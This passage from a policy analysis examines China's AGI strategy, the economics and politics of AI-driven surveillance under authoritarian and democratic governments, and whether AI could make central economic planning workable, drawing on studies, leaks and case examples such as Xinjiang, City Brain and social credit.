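Chinese AI funding is consistent with this account. The developer Zhipu AI has raised about 2 billion dollars in total, while Microsoft alone has invested 13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. China has other problems to spend money on, too. Bequelin points out that its output per person is about a sixth of America's and that around 300 million Chinese live on less than 8.30 dollars a day.

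Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, reads the same policies the opposite way. He traces the goal of AGI to the 2017 national AI plan, which listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research goals. Local governments then adopted it, starting in 2020, when the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and two years later Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. Johnson sees diffusion and frontier research as parts of one strategy, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which one Beijing prefers.

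Johnson's evidence is strongest for the cities, whose documents explicitly mention AGI. It is weaker for AI Plus, because the passages he quotes from that programme are about agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", which he has to describe as "AGI-adjacent" or "applied AGI" to make his point. The Beijing institute complicates both sides' arguments. Johnson treats it as a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI, but its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks that AGI needs a body. China could therefore be serious about AGI without running the same race as American companies.

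Johnson is probably right that the Chinese state wants AGI, and the five-year plan published after his article adds to his case. But wanting AGI is different from racing for it. A government that feared ruin if it came second would spend far more and give up other goals, and Beijing has not done so.

Chinese leaders might change their minds and redirect money and chips to AGI within months if an American model gave its owners an obvious military advantage. Some Chinese companies are already willing to pursue it. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that AGI is certain and that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. The shift would probably be visible, because the state would have to take computing power away from other users. The diffusion reading therefore describes what China is doing now well, but it can't support a promise about what China will do in 2028.

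This view also offers little comfort to people who fear AI-run control, because spreading AI through a society includes putting it in police stations and government offices. Bequelin argues that the Chinese Communist Party has long used technology to learn what people think before they act on it, and that talk of a race distracts from this. He finds similar practices in the United States, where police use facial recognition on a large scale and officials have asked technology companies to identify people who criticise immigration officers online. He says the two countries increasingly differ in degree rather than kind, which underrates what courts and elections can still undo. But he is right that neither country needs AGI for any of this, so AI-run control could spread even if nobody races to AGI.

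### What Beijing says it wants

China's official position is that countries should develop AI together. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that calls for AI to always remain under human control, supports a role for the United Nations, and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The last point is aimed at American chip controls. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also offered to help developing countries and praised open-source AI.

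In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists also launched an association, with government support, as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It proposed international cooperation against substantial AI risks. The international network of these institutes had no Chinese members. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see this as a missed opportunity and think there is far more room for cooperation than policymakers in Washington assume.

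Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), discussed shared terms for AI risks in September 2026. Shared terms matter in practice because "AI safety" can mean two things in Chinese policy, and two governments cannot keep an agreement that they understand differently. Because CICIR has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, its researchers are not independent scholars, but they are a useful guide to what the security services are willing to discuss.

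There are reasons to be cynical about Beijing's proposals. They call for the leading country to share its technology and stop restricting chips, which would benefit a country that is behind. Beijing gives up little by making them while Washington refuses to take part. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders, at a summit that Xi chaired, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The 2023 initiative also opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' social systems, and a censor could apply that to a foreign chatbot that answers questions about Tiananmen.

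An offer made out of self-interest can still have value, because governments keep agreements mostly when it suits them, and the party has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can control. A more serious difficulty is that Beijing mainly proposes to share AI and says much less about limiting it. It rejects a slowdown, which a country several months behind could see as a promise to stay behind. Its support for open models also makes some kinds of restraint harder, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Beijing's stated position gives American negotiators a basis for talks on common definitions, accidents and human control. But China has so far offered little more than the United States has on the pace of development, the issue that matters most in *The Manhattan Trap*.

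## Does AI surveillance keep rulers in power and speed up innovation?

Facial recognition is the best-documented case in which an authoritarian government seems to have gained both political control and state power from the same purchases. If police contracts with facial recognition companies caused both gains, an authoritarian state can avoid the trade-off between control and power in at least one technology.

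In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested both parts of this claim. They used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. One city police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

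### From unrest to purchases

The economists compared each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. Purchases of facial recognition rose in the quarter after unrest and had risen only slightly before it. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (18 more incidents), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher (roughly 0.7 more contracts). The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so a few cities with frequent unrest may account for much of the result.

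A factory closure could cause protests and also change what the police buy, so the economists used the weather to find unrest whose cause was unrelated to police purchases. They fed 18 measurements from local weather stations into a statistical procedure that keeps the best predictors of unrest and drops the rest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Thunder itself gives police no reason to buy facial recognition, so if purchases rise after this kind of weather, unrest is probably the reason. The effect of unrest on purchases, estimated this way, was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

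That figure is probably too high. The procedure divides the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather also predicted unrest poorly unless it was combined with protests elsewhere, which may have political causes of their own. Still, both methods produced estimates in the same direction, and the police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

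### From purchases to fewer protests

Police forces that expect trouble buy more AI, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would make it look like a cause of protest. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favours protest has less effect where the police already own more facial recognition. When the weather raises predicted unrest by one standard deviation, actual unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, by 0.69 where the stock is one standard deviation above average, and by 0.46 where it is two above.

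Cameras without facial recognition made no difference to unrest, but cameras and AI together had a larger effect than AI alone. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies did not clearly reduce unrest, which counts against the idea that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This partly supports Amodei's fear that AI will make rulers less dependent on human enforcers, although a city force that recruits fewer patrol officers still has many of them.

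Unlike the weather, the stock of facial recognition does not vary by chance, and a police force that buys more of it may also have better informers or visit more activists at home before a protest. The economists checked for several such differences, including police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, but they had no data on informers. GDELT also relies on news reports, so if police became better at keeping protests out of the news, they would appear to have prevented them. The economists reply that Chinese censors mostly leave local unrest alone and that their results hold for both more and less sensitive incidents. This answers the concern well for wage disputes, but less well for protests against the party.

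Yang's finding that repression makes censorship software less accurate is compatible with these results, because censorship and facial recognition are different tasks. Fear changes what people write, which makes it harder for software to classify posts by their meaning, but it does not change the faces that a facial recognition system compares with identity photographs. Police can therefore be good at finding a particular protester and still have little idea how many people agree with him.

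Fewer protests may not keep a ruler in office, either. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright examined 91 dictatorships, 37 of which collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived had used more digital repression on average. But the study's measure of repression included internet shutdowns and online censorship as well as surveillance, and governments able to run such systems probably also have better police and more money, which could help explain their survival. Surveillance did not prevent China's protests of November 2022, which took place in some of the most heavily watched cities in the world. Police used phone records and facial recognition to track down participants afterwards, which may have discouraged further protests.

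### What police contracts did for companies

The other half of *AI-tocracy* follows companies after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Chinese companies must register new software, so the economists could count each company's products before and after the contract. They used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer. These are its main estimates for the two years after a contract:

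| Extra software products | Compared with companies that won no contract | Compared with companies whose first contract came from another public body | The second comparison, adjusted for company size and contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 10.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| For government | 3.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| For commercial customers | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The first row is larger than the other two together because some software had no clear customer. The companies with police contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, so the contracts probably caused much of the increase. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer. Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although the economists found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

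None of the numbers in the last column differs reliably from zero. When the economists used weather to predict unrest, the adjusted effects on total and commercial software were similar in size and did differ reliably from zero. Beraja and colleagues object that adjusting for contract value removes one way a contract helps a company. They are right, but their point suggests that much of the benefit came from the money. A hospital that paid as much might have helped the companies nearly as well, and a democratic government could also provide such funding.

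The number of products is also a poor measure of their importance. The paper acknowledges that most were small inventions, and that it could not measure whether facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. It does not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that the country's AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### Government data in commercial products

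Money is one possible explanation. Another, proposed by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, is that police contracts also give companies data they could not get elsewhere. A company that works for the police can train its software on street video that shows the same faces many times from different angles. It can then adapt the software for a shop that wants to track customers from shelf to shelf.

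In the economists' model, a company's commercial output depends on government data, private data, inputs that all its products can share, and inputs that only one product can use at a time. A police contract supplies government data and may lead the company to build shared tools for storing video. But engineers working for the police cannot also work for shops. Commercial output rises only if the data and tools add more to it than the lost engineering time would have.

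To separate the effect of data from the effect of money, the economists compared police contracts in prefectures with many cameras per person and prefectures with few. Over three years, companies with contracts in the prefectures with many cameras produced about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20 percent on their output before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more government products. These companies were older and better funded to begin with, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the result.

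The economists used the number of nearby cameras to infer what data each company received, which they did not observe directly. The legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute this inference in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. They read procurement contracts and regulations and found tight limits on what companies may do with government data. They argue that companies often rely on public data, synthetic data or their own data instead.

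Both accounts could be partly right. A contract may bar a company from keeping police video without barring it from reusing software trained on that video, and the economists' model treats keeping the video and reusing the software as equivalent. But if companies mostly train on other data even for police work, the mechanism fails, and some other feature of heavily watched prefectures must explain the extra products. Cheng and Lim document the rules but don't measure how often companies obey them.

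If the mechanism is real, the people filmed bear most of the harm. A VoxChina summary of the research describes China's interest in surveillance as aligned with AI innovation, but possibly harmful to privacy.

### Why language models may be different

All this evidence concerns facial recognition in the 2010s, when the police could give developers the face images and money they needed. Street video is of little use for training language models, which also need far more computing power and must not give answers the government forbids.

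The later history of China's AI industry is a rough test of whether police data gives companies a lasting advantage in AI as a whole. If it did, at least one of the country's best-known facial recognition start-ups should probably have kept its lead. SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk all sold to the police, but none of them leads in language models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's models out of an online shopping and cloud company. The facial recognition industry did help by training people, since the founder of MiniMax, a successful model developer, had been a vice-president at SenseTime.

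Police work also hurt some Chinese AI companies abroad. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports of American technology to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the camera maker Hikvision, among others, because of their part in repression in Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* counts the software that companies produced after police contracts but does not deduct what China's AI industry lost through such sanctions.

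Language models may still make surveillance more effective. They can summarise a suspect's messages or search thousands of police reports for a name, and a police force can download a capable open model for free. A government could then use AI to strengthen its political control without signing a contract that would help pay for the next model. The effect on protest described in *AI-tocracy* could therefore persist without the effect on innovation.

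### Repression in place of public spending

Surveillance may also lead governments to spend less on the public. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that rulers who cannot identify their opponents have to buy off the whole population, for instance with better public services. Once surveillance reveals who the opponents are, rulers can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

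In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 50 would organise a revolt. Services that keep everyone content cost 10 per person, or 10,000 in all, and detaining one person costs 100. If the police must detain 400 people to be sure of catching the 50, repression costs 40,000, so the ruler pays for services instead. If surveillance lets them catch the same 50 by detaining 60, repression costs 6,000, and the ruler can save money by cutting the services.

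Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties, which introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county introduced one, it spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The counties may have differed in other ways, and these systems predated modern facial recognition. But the result suggests a harm that *AI-tocracy* does not measure. If the missing public goods are schools and roads, a regime can become more secure while its economy slowly weakens, even as its camera companies prosper.

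Security spending rose in these counties, so police surveillance did not save money. The decline in police hiring reported in *AI-tocracy* is consistent with this, since a force can hire fewer people and spend more on equipment. Xu's theory also depends on police being able to tell opponents from everyone else. If they cannot, better technology may only help them detain more people.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

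In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, the police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' mobile app and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type and electricity use. It listed 36 types of people whom officers should pay attention to, including people who avoided the front door, seldom spoke to neighbours or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

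Some of the platform's rules were very simple. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the platform could send an officer to find out why. This rule flags anyone who borrows a brother's car. It does not require machine learning, and the platform's power came partly from the number of officers available to act on its alerts.

In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious", according to leaked government bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the *China Cables*. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

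China has published no error rate for the platform, so nobody outside the government knows how often it identified the wrong person. But a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons they were detained. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that the platform had flagged the vast majority of them for lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran, switching off a phone repeatedly or using a file-sharing app. Only about a tenth were detained on accusations of terrorism or extremism. In ordinary police work, the flags for lawful behaviour would count as false alarms, but officials who wanted to detain large numbers of devout Uyghurs may have thought the platform was working well.

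Xinjiang is a poor test of whether AI reduces unrest. The government introduced its surveillance platform there along with mass internment, new police stations and a large increase in police numbers, so nobody can separate the platform's effect from theirs. Xinjiang also fits poorly with the argument that surveillance speeds up innovation, since a state-owned defence group built the platform. The main estimates in *AI-tocracy* leave out contracts with provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* still finds an effect on companies' software when it excludes Xinjiang altogether, so China's harshest surveillance contributed little to the evidence that surveillance helps business.

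### Newer systems

Evidence on language models in police work is recent and consists mostly of plans and purchases, which show what officials want to build but not that the systems work. *The party's AI*, by Ryan and colleagues, describes AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, as well as state-backed work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models would fill a gap, because software that reads only Chinese misses much of what these minorities write.

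A leaked dataset that TechCrunch reported on in March 2025 is closer to a system in actual use. It contained 133,000 examples of text for a language model to sort by political sensitivity, including a complaint about corrupt police. The newest entries dated from December 2024. Nobody has established who made the dataset.

American developers have also seen signs of this work in their own products. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit sales material and fix code for a tool meant to find posts about protests in Western countries and report them to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help planning a "warning model" that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. Procurement notices rarely show such intentions so openly. But OpenAI sees only its own users, so its reports will miss an official who uses a Chinese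 model on a police server, and someone who drafts a proposal with ChatGPT may never win the contract.

### Sales abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists who wrote *AI-tocracy*, found that China has a larger advantage in exporting surveillance AI than in exporting other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases from the United States did not follow this pattern, nor did their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology.

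The timing of the purchases suggests that foreign governments buy for the same reason as Chinese police forces. The buyers' institutions got worse over the same period, but a president who is already weakening the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan. The study is therefore stronger evidence that China equips governments whose institutions are declining than that its equipment causes the decline.

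Documents leaked in 2025 show that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with links to the creators of China's internet censorship system, supplied equipment to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The equipment inspects internet traffic, blocks tools for avoiding censorship and can trace individual users. Much of this is network engineering that involves little AI, but it gives those governments the data that an AI system would need.

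Governments that buy surveillance technology cannot always use it as they want. Serbia bought Huawei cameras for Belgrade, but after public protests its government twice withdrew draft laws that would have allowed police to use facial recognition with them.

### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies also buy AI surveillance systems. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found them in at least 75 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. He recorded only whether a country used the technology, not how much, so a border gate in Denmark counted the same as mass surveillance in Xinjiang. The figures reflect wealth as much as politics.

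London's Metropolitan Police uses vans with facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by on busy streets with a watchlist. By its own count, it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and had ten false alerts. Critics object to scanning millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and point out that most of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. They can make that argument because the police publish the numbers. In the United States, Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition match.

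These corrections came after the harm, and they work best when someone is clearly responsible. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under security or military bodies often escape formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that nobody answers for misuse. A Texas case fits the second pattern. In May 2025, according to 404 Media, a sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 number-plate cameras, many of them in other states, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety. Towns that had bought cameras to find stolen cars had no say in the search.

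Democracies can also turn security spending into commercial products, although an authoritarian state may collect more data and face fewer lawsuits. *AI-tocracy* compares China's police contracts with American military research, which helped to create the internet, and with Israel's military support for its technology industry.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could learn more from existing records. China's procurement database lists losing bids for some contracts, so they could compare companies that narrowly won police work before 2020 with companies that narrowly lost. If the winners went on to build better language models, and not just more camera software, the advantage extends beyond facial recognition. Researchers could settle the dispute over government data with company records of which data went into which product, but publishing those records would be risky for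 a Chinese company.

Political control is harder to test. A government could introduce a surveillance system in randomly chosen cities, and researchers could then count protests from satellite images or anonymous interviews instead of the news. Police ministries are unlikely to agree to this, so the best substitute is to repeat the study of weather and unrest with data from after 2020, when police had better software and the economy was growing more slowly. Even a clear fall in local protests would not show that the regime as a whole had become safer. To test that, researchers would need to follow many authoritarian governments through serious crises and compare those with similar wealth and policing but different surveillance systems. Too few governments have had modern AI surveillance for long enough to make that comparison.

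## Can a central government run an economy and a society better with AI?

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted that planned economies would grow over the next thirty years. He said so much data was now available that people had something like "an X-ray machine and a CT machine for the world economy" and might be able to find the market's invisible hand. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*, from an American institute that campaigns for free markets, quotes the speech to refute it. Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage* (2018) reported a similar view from Andrew Ng, who had set up AI teams at Google and Baidu. Ng thought data and fast computers let information "flow very quickly to the center", so central planning could begin to challenge the free market.

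If Ma and Ng are right, one of the main reasons to expect a trade-off between control and power no longer holds. Facial recognition helps a government find its opponents but doesn't help it supply goods. A government that could also plan production well would no longer need independent firms and free prices to become rich. The Elcano Royal Institute's *100 years after the Russian Revolution* describes a milder version of the idea, in which the state uses data to manage the market better in real time. It adds that Chinese economists who favour this think a larger surveillance state may be necessary.

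### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist government could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells machines, so machines have no market price. Suppose the government can build a bridge from steel or from concrete. It can count the tonnes of material and hours of work each bridge needs, but without prices it has no common unit for comparing them.

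Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for steel and tells factory managers to treat it as given. If the factories ask for 12 million tonnes and the mills produce 10 million, the board raises the price until the two amounts match. In an essay published in 1967, Lange called the market an old-fashioned computing device and thought an electronic computer could solve the same equations in less than a second.

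Friedrich Hayek thought both sides had assumed away the main difficulty. He argued in 1945 that the data for an economic plan are never "given" to a single mind (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, 2025). A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine jams in damp weather. Hayek also argued that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, and that it changes while the planner is still collecting it (*The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, 2026). Prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise without having to know why.

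Hayek later added that competition creates knowledge as well as spreading it. Nobody knows whether people want a new kind of telephone until a company offers one for sale, so a planner cannot collect that fact in advance.

The three economists were partly arguing about different obstacles. A planner has to calculate the plan, find out what people want and can produce, and decide what the economy should aim for. Faster computers help mainly with the calculation.

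### Calculating the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to calculate an optimal plan. His method, linear programming, finds the quantities of each good that best meet a chosen goal without using more labour, steel or machine time than the country has. It also produces a "shadow price" for each resource, which measures how much one extra unit would improve the result. Planners can use these prices to compare steel with concrete without a market, contrary to Mises's strongest claim, but they first need a goal and accurate data.

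The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*) estimated how long such a calculation would take, using the best guarantee he knew for solving a linear program. With n quantities to choose, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of steps grows in proportion to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε). If the constraints increase in step with the goods, that is roughly n^3.5, so ten times as many goods need 10^3.5, or about 3,200, times as much work. Accepting a rougher plan saves little work, because the number of steps depends on ε only through log(1/ε).

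The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could solve a plan with that many variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in each place as a separate good. The middle column below uses his formula. The last column also starts from one second for 12 million variables, but uses a faster method that Cohen, Lee and Song published in 2019, in which the work grows roughly as n^2.37, where n is the number of variables.

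| Places in the plan | Work grows as n^3.5 | Work grows as n^2.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 10 | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 4 months | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 5 months |

The newer method is too cumbersome for practical use, but it shows how much the feasibility of planning depends on the exponent. Both formulas are also worst-case guarantees. Shalizi considered whether an economy might be easier to plan because it splits into separate parts, but rejected this because everything uses labour. Even a fully connected economy can be simpler than the worst case, though, because most products need only a few dozen of the millions of possible inputs. Programs that exploit this already solve very large problems. In 2024, Google's researchers reported that their program had handled linear programs with 12 billion non-zero coefficients.

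So *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, has some reason to claim that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an issue. The claim goes too far for any industry with large fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel whether it carries one passenger or two hundred, and linear programming cannot represent such a cost. No general method solves such problems quickly at this scale. Markets also handle them badly, often producing monopolies, as Shalizi points out.

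### What the centre can learn

A planner who asks everyone to report everything once will probably fail, even with unlimited computing power. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) proves that in some cases people who exchange several rounds of messages need to send exponentially less information than people who each send the planner one report. A family could never finish valuing every possible basket of groceries, but it can quickly say what it would buy at given prices. The paper presents this as support for Hayek. However, the result doesn't apply to a planner who also asks questions in rounds, as Lange's board did. The paper describes such planners as essentially simulating a market.

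AI could also make local knowledge easier to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it digitises records, learns skills that people cannot explain from recordings of them at work, and finds patterns that no person could. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone can obtain a share α of the uncoordinated value. Headquarters can process the affairs of only K managers. If it can obtain their local knowledge, central ownership is more efficient whenever

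λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of 50 shops is sure to do better only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by 2.41. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a factor of 1.20 is enough. But if managers cannot pass on what they know, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

Retail chains have already used technology to centralize decisions. In the 1980s the American company Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked every store to its head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each store stocked.

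Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also give local decision-makers knowledge that the center now holds. A restaurant owner with good AI might no longer need a franchise's headquarters for its knowledge of marketing and supply chains. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies, which seems right. Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices, loses customers to rivals when it guesses wrong, and could go bankrupt. A national planner would have to do without these corrections or invent substitutes.

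*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* argues that ordinary machine learning can predict demand where consumption changes slowly, as it does for rice or electricity. Mises Wire objects that records of past purchases cannot reveal future preferences. This goes too far for rice, since supermarkets forecast demand for it every day. The objection is much more convincing for products that nobody has sold yet. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that the *Financial Times* columnist John Thornhill raised the same worry when he questioned how innovative an economy planned with data could be.

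Better sensors can also make it harder for officials to lie to the central government. Chinese cities could once alter air pollution readings before reporting them, until the government installed monitors that send their data automatically. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, then rose by about 35 percent. The new readings were probably more accurate, but officials could still tamper with the monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors there and were later convicted.

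### Deciding what the economy is for

Even with perfect data and perfect calculations, planners still need a goal. Someone has to decide how many towels the country will give up for one more hospital bed, and make similar choices for millions of goods. A company can make such choices by comparing their effects on its profit. Shalizi explains that profit cannot be the goal of a whole planned economy, because the planners themselves set the prices used to calculate it.

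A dictator has this problem too, even without elections. He is one person and has no real opinion about most goods, so he has to delegate the choices, and officials then bargain over them. Democratic planners would have much the same difficulty, because voters can compare only short summaries of plans, and filling in the details requires further choices about values. In a market, people with more money have more say in these choices. Shalizi thinks this can let the whims of the rich count for more than the needs of the poor, so he does not accept every market outcome either.

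A government might use a language model to survey millions of citizens about their preferences and summarise the answers. This would not settle whose preferences should prevail, and people who fear punishment might lie. Faster planning could also make a badly chosen goal more harmful, because officials would reach it sooner.

In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work but thinks even benign centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks. He also notes that a few large companies lead AI development and gather information centrally. A market economy might therefore lose some of the dispersed decision-making that Hayek valued, even without government planning.

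### City Brain

China has not done what Ma predicted. The NDRC, its planning agency, says markets set the prices of more than 97 percent of goods and services. The AI Plus programme works largely through firms that buy and sell at those prices. City governments have gone further in areas where prices play little part, such as traffic, neighbourhood disputes and public conduct.

Traffic is an easy case for central control because most people want shorter journeys and cameras can measure the flow directly. Alibaba and Hangzhou officials reported that City Brain raised average traffic speeds in the Xiaoshan district by 15 percent and halved ambulance response times. Between 2016 and 2018, Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities.

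That ranking came from AutoNavi, a mapping company that Alibaba owns. Hangzhou was also building metro lines and restricting car use, and a city's rank can fall because traffic elsewhere gets worse. Other research makes a smaller benefit plausible. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Wu et al., 2025) estimated that signals adjusted with traffic data cut rush-hour journey times by 11 percent in China's 100 most congested cities. That is a useful saving, but adjusting traffic signals doesn't require choosing between hospital beds and towels, as a national plan does.

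A city platform is harder to judge when officials can change its goal. In 2020 Hangzhou helped pioneer health codes, which used a colour on people's phones to show whether they could move around during the pandemic. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, in central China, turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, although they posed no health risk. Many had been trying to recover frozen savings, and some had travelled to the city to protest. The authorities punished five officials. Better data on infections would not have prevented this misuse, because the officials were not using the codes to control infections.

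### Grid management

Grid management deals with Hayek's problem partly by hiring people to gather local information. A local government divides a neighbourhood into cells, often of a few hundred households, and assigns workers to each. They report broken street lamps, fire hazards, quarrels and new residents, usually through a phone app. Beijing's Dongcheng district introduced the method in 2004, and by 2020 officials counted about 4.5 million grid workers across China. AI can sort their reports and send each to the right department, but someone still has to notice problems such as an elderly resident who has stopped answering his door.

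Few studies measure whether the system improves people's lives. The political scientist Minxin Pei, writing in *China Leadership Monitor* in 2021, thought its cost and complexity had so far limited what it achieved. Official figures tend to be counts of reports received and cases closed. A worker who must submit ten reports a day may photograph ten trivial problems, so a rising total can reflect either better service or more paperwork.

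Beijing's complaints hotline, 12345, has a better measure because staff call residents back and ask whether their problem was solved. The city ranks more than 300 subdistricts and townships on the answers, which gives their leaders a strong reason to act. The official resolution rate rose from 53 percent in 2019 to over 90 percent within a few years. The rise probably reflects some real repairs, but local officials can improve their scores either by fixing a problem or by persuading the caller to say it was fixed, and the published rate does not separate the two.

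The central government can notice when its measurements go wrong. In December 2023 the party's cyberspace commission issued guidelines against "formalism at the fingertips", its term for apps that make officials spend their time checking in, collecting points and uploading proof of work. The guidelines also suggest that digital government had made the old habit of working to please inspectors easier to spread.

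### Social credit has no single national score

China has no national social credit score for every citizen, although many foreign accounts describe one. Wright wrote in 2018 that the scheme would compute an "integrated grade" of each person's conduct, and Axios reported that the government assigns people a "score".

Social credit in China is a loose collection of financial records, company ratings, official blacklists and local experiments. The Supreme People's Court lists people who have not obeyed a judgment, often one to repay a debt. By the end of 2018, authorities had used these lists to block about 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. They said that some 3.5 million people had met their legal obligations under pressure from the lists, but they did not show how many would have done so anyway.

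In March 2025 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 guidelines on social credit. They cover government bodies, companies, other organisations and individuals. They call for more sharing of records through a national platform and require penalties to have a legal basis. The guidelines do not give every citizen a single score, but a shared platform could make it easier for officials to punish one person in several areas of life.

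Some local governments did create scores. In 2010 Suining county, in eastern China, graded residents from A to D and took points away for some kinds of petitioning, which penalised people for bringing the government complaints it needed to hear. State media compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates of the Japanese occupation. Rongcheng, a coastal city, later started residents at 1,000 points and rewarded acts such as volunteering, although a city can count volunteers' hours more easily than it can tell whether their work helped anyone.

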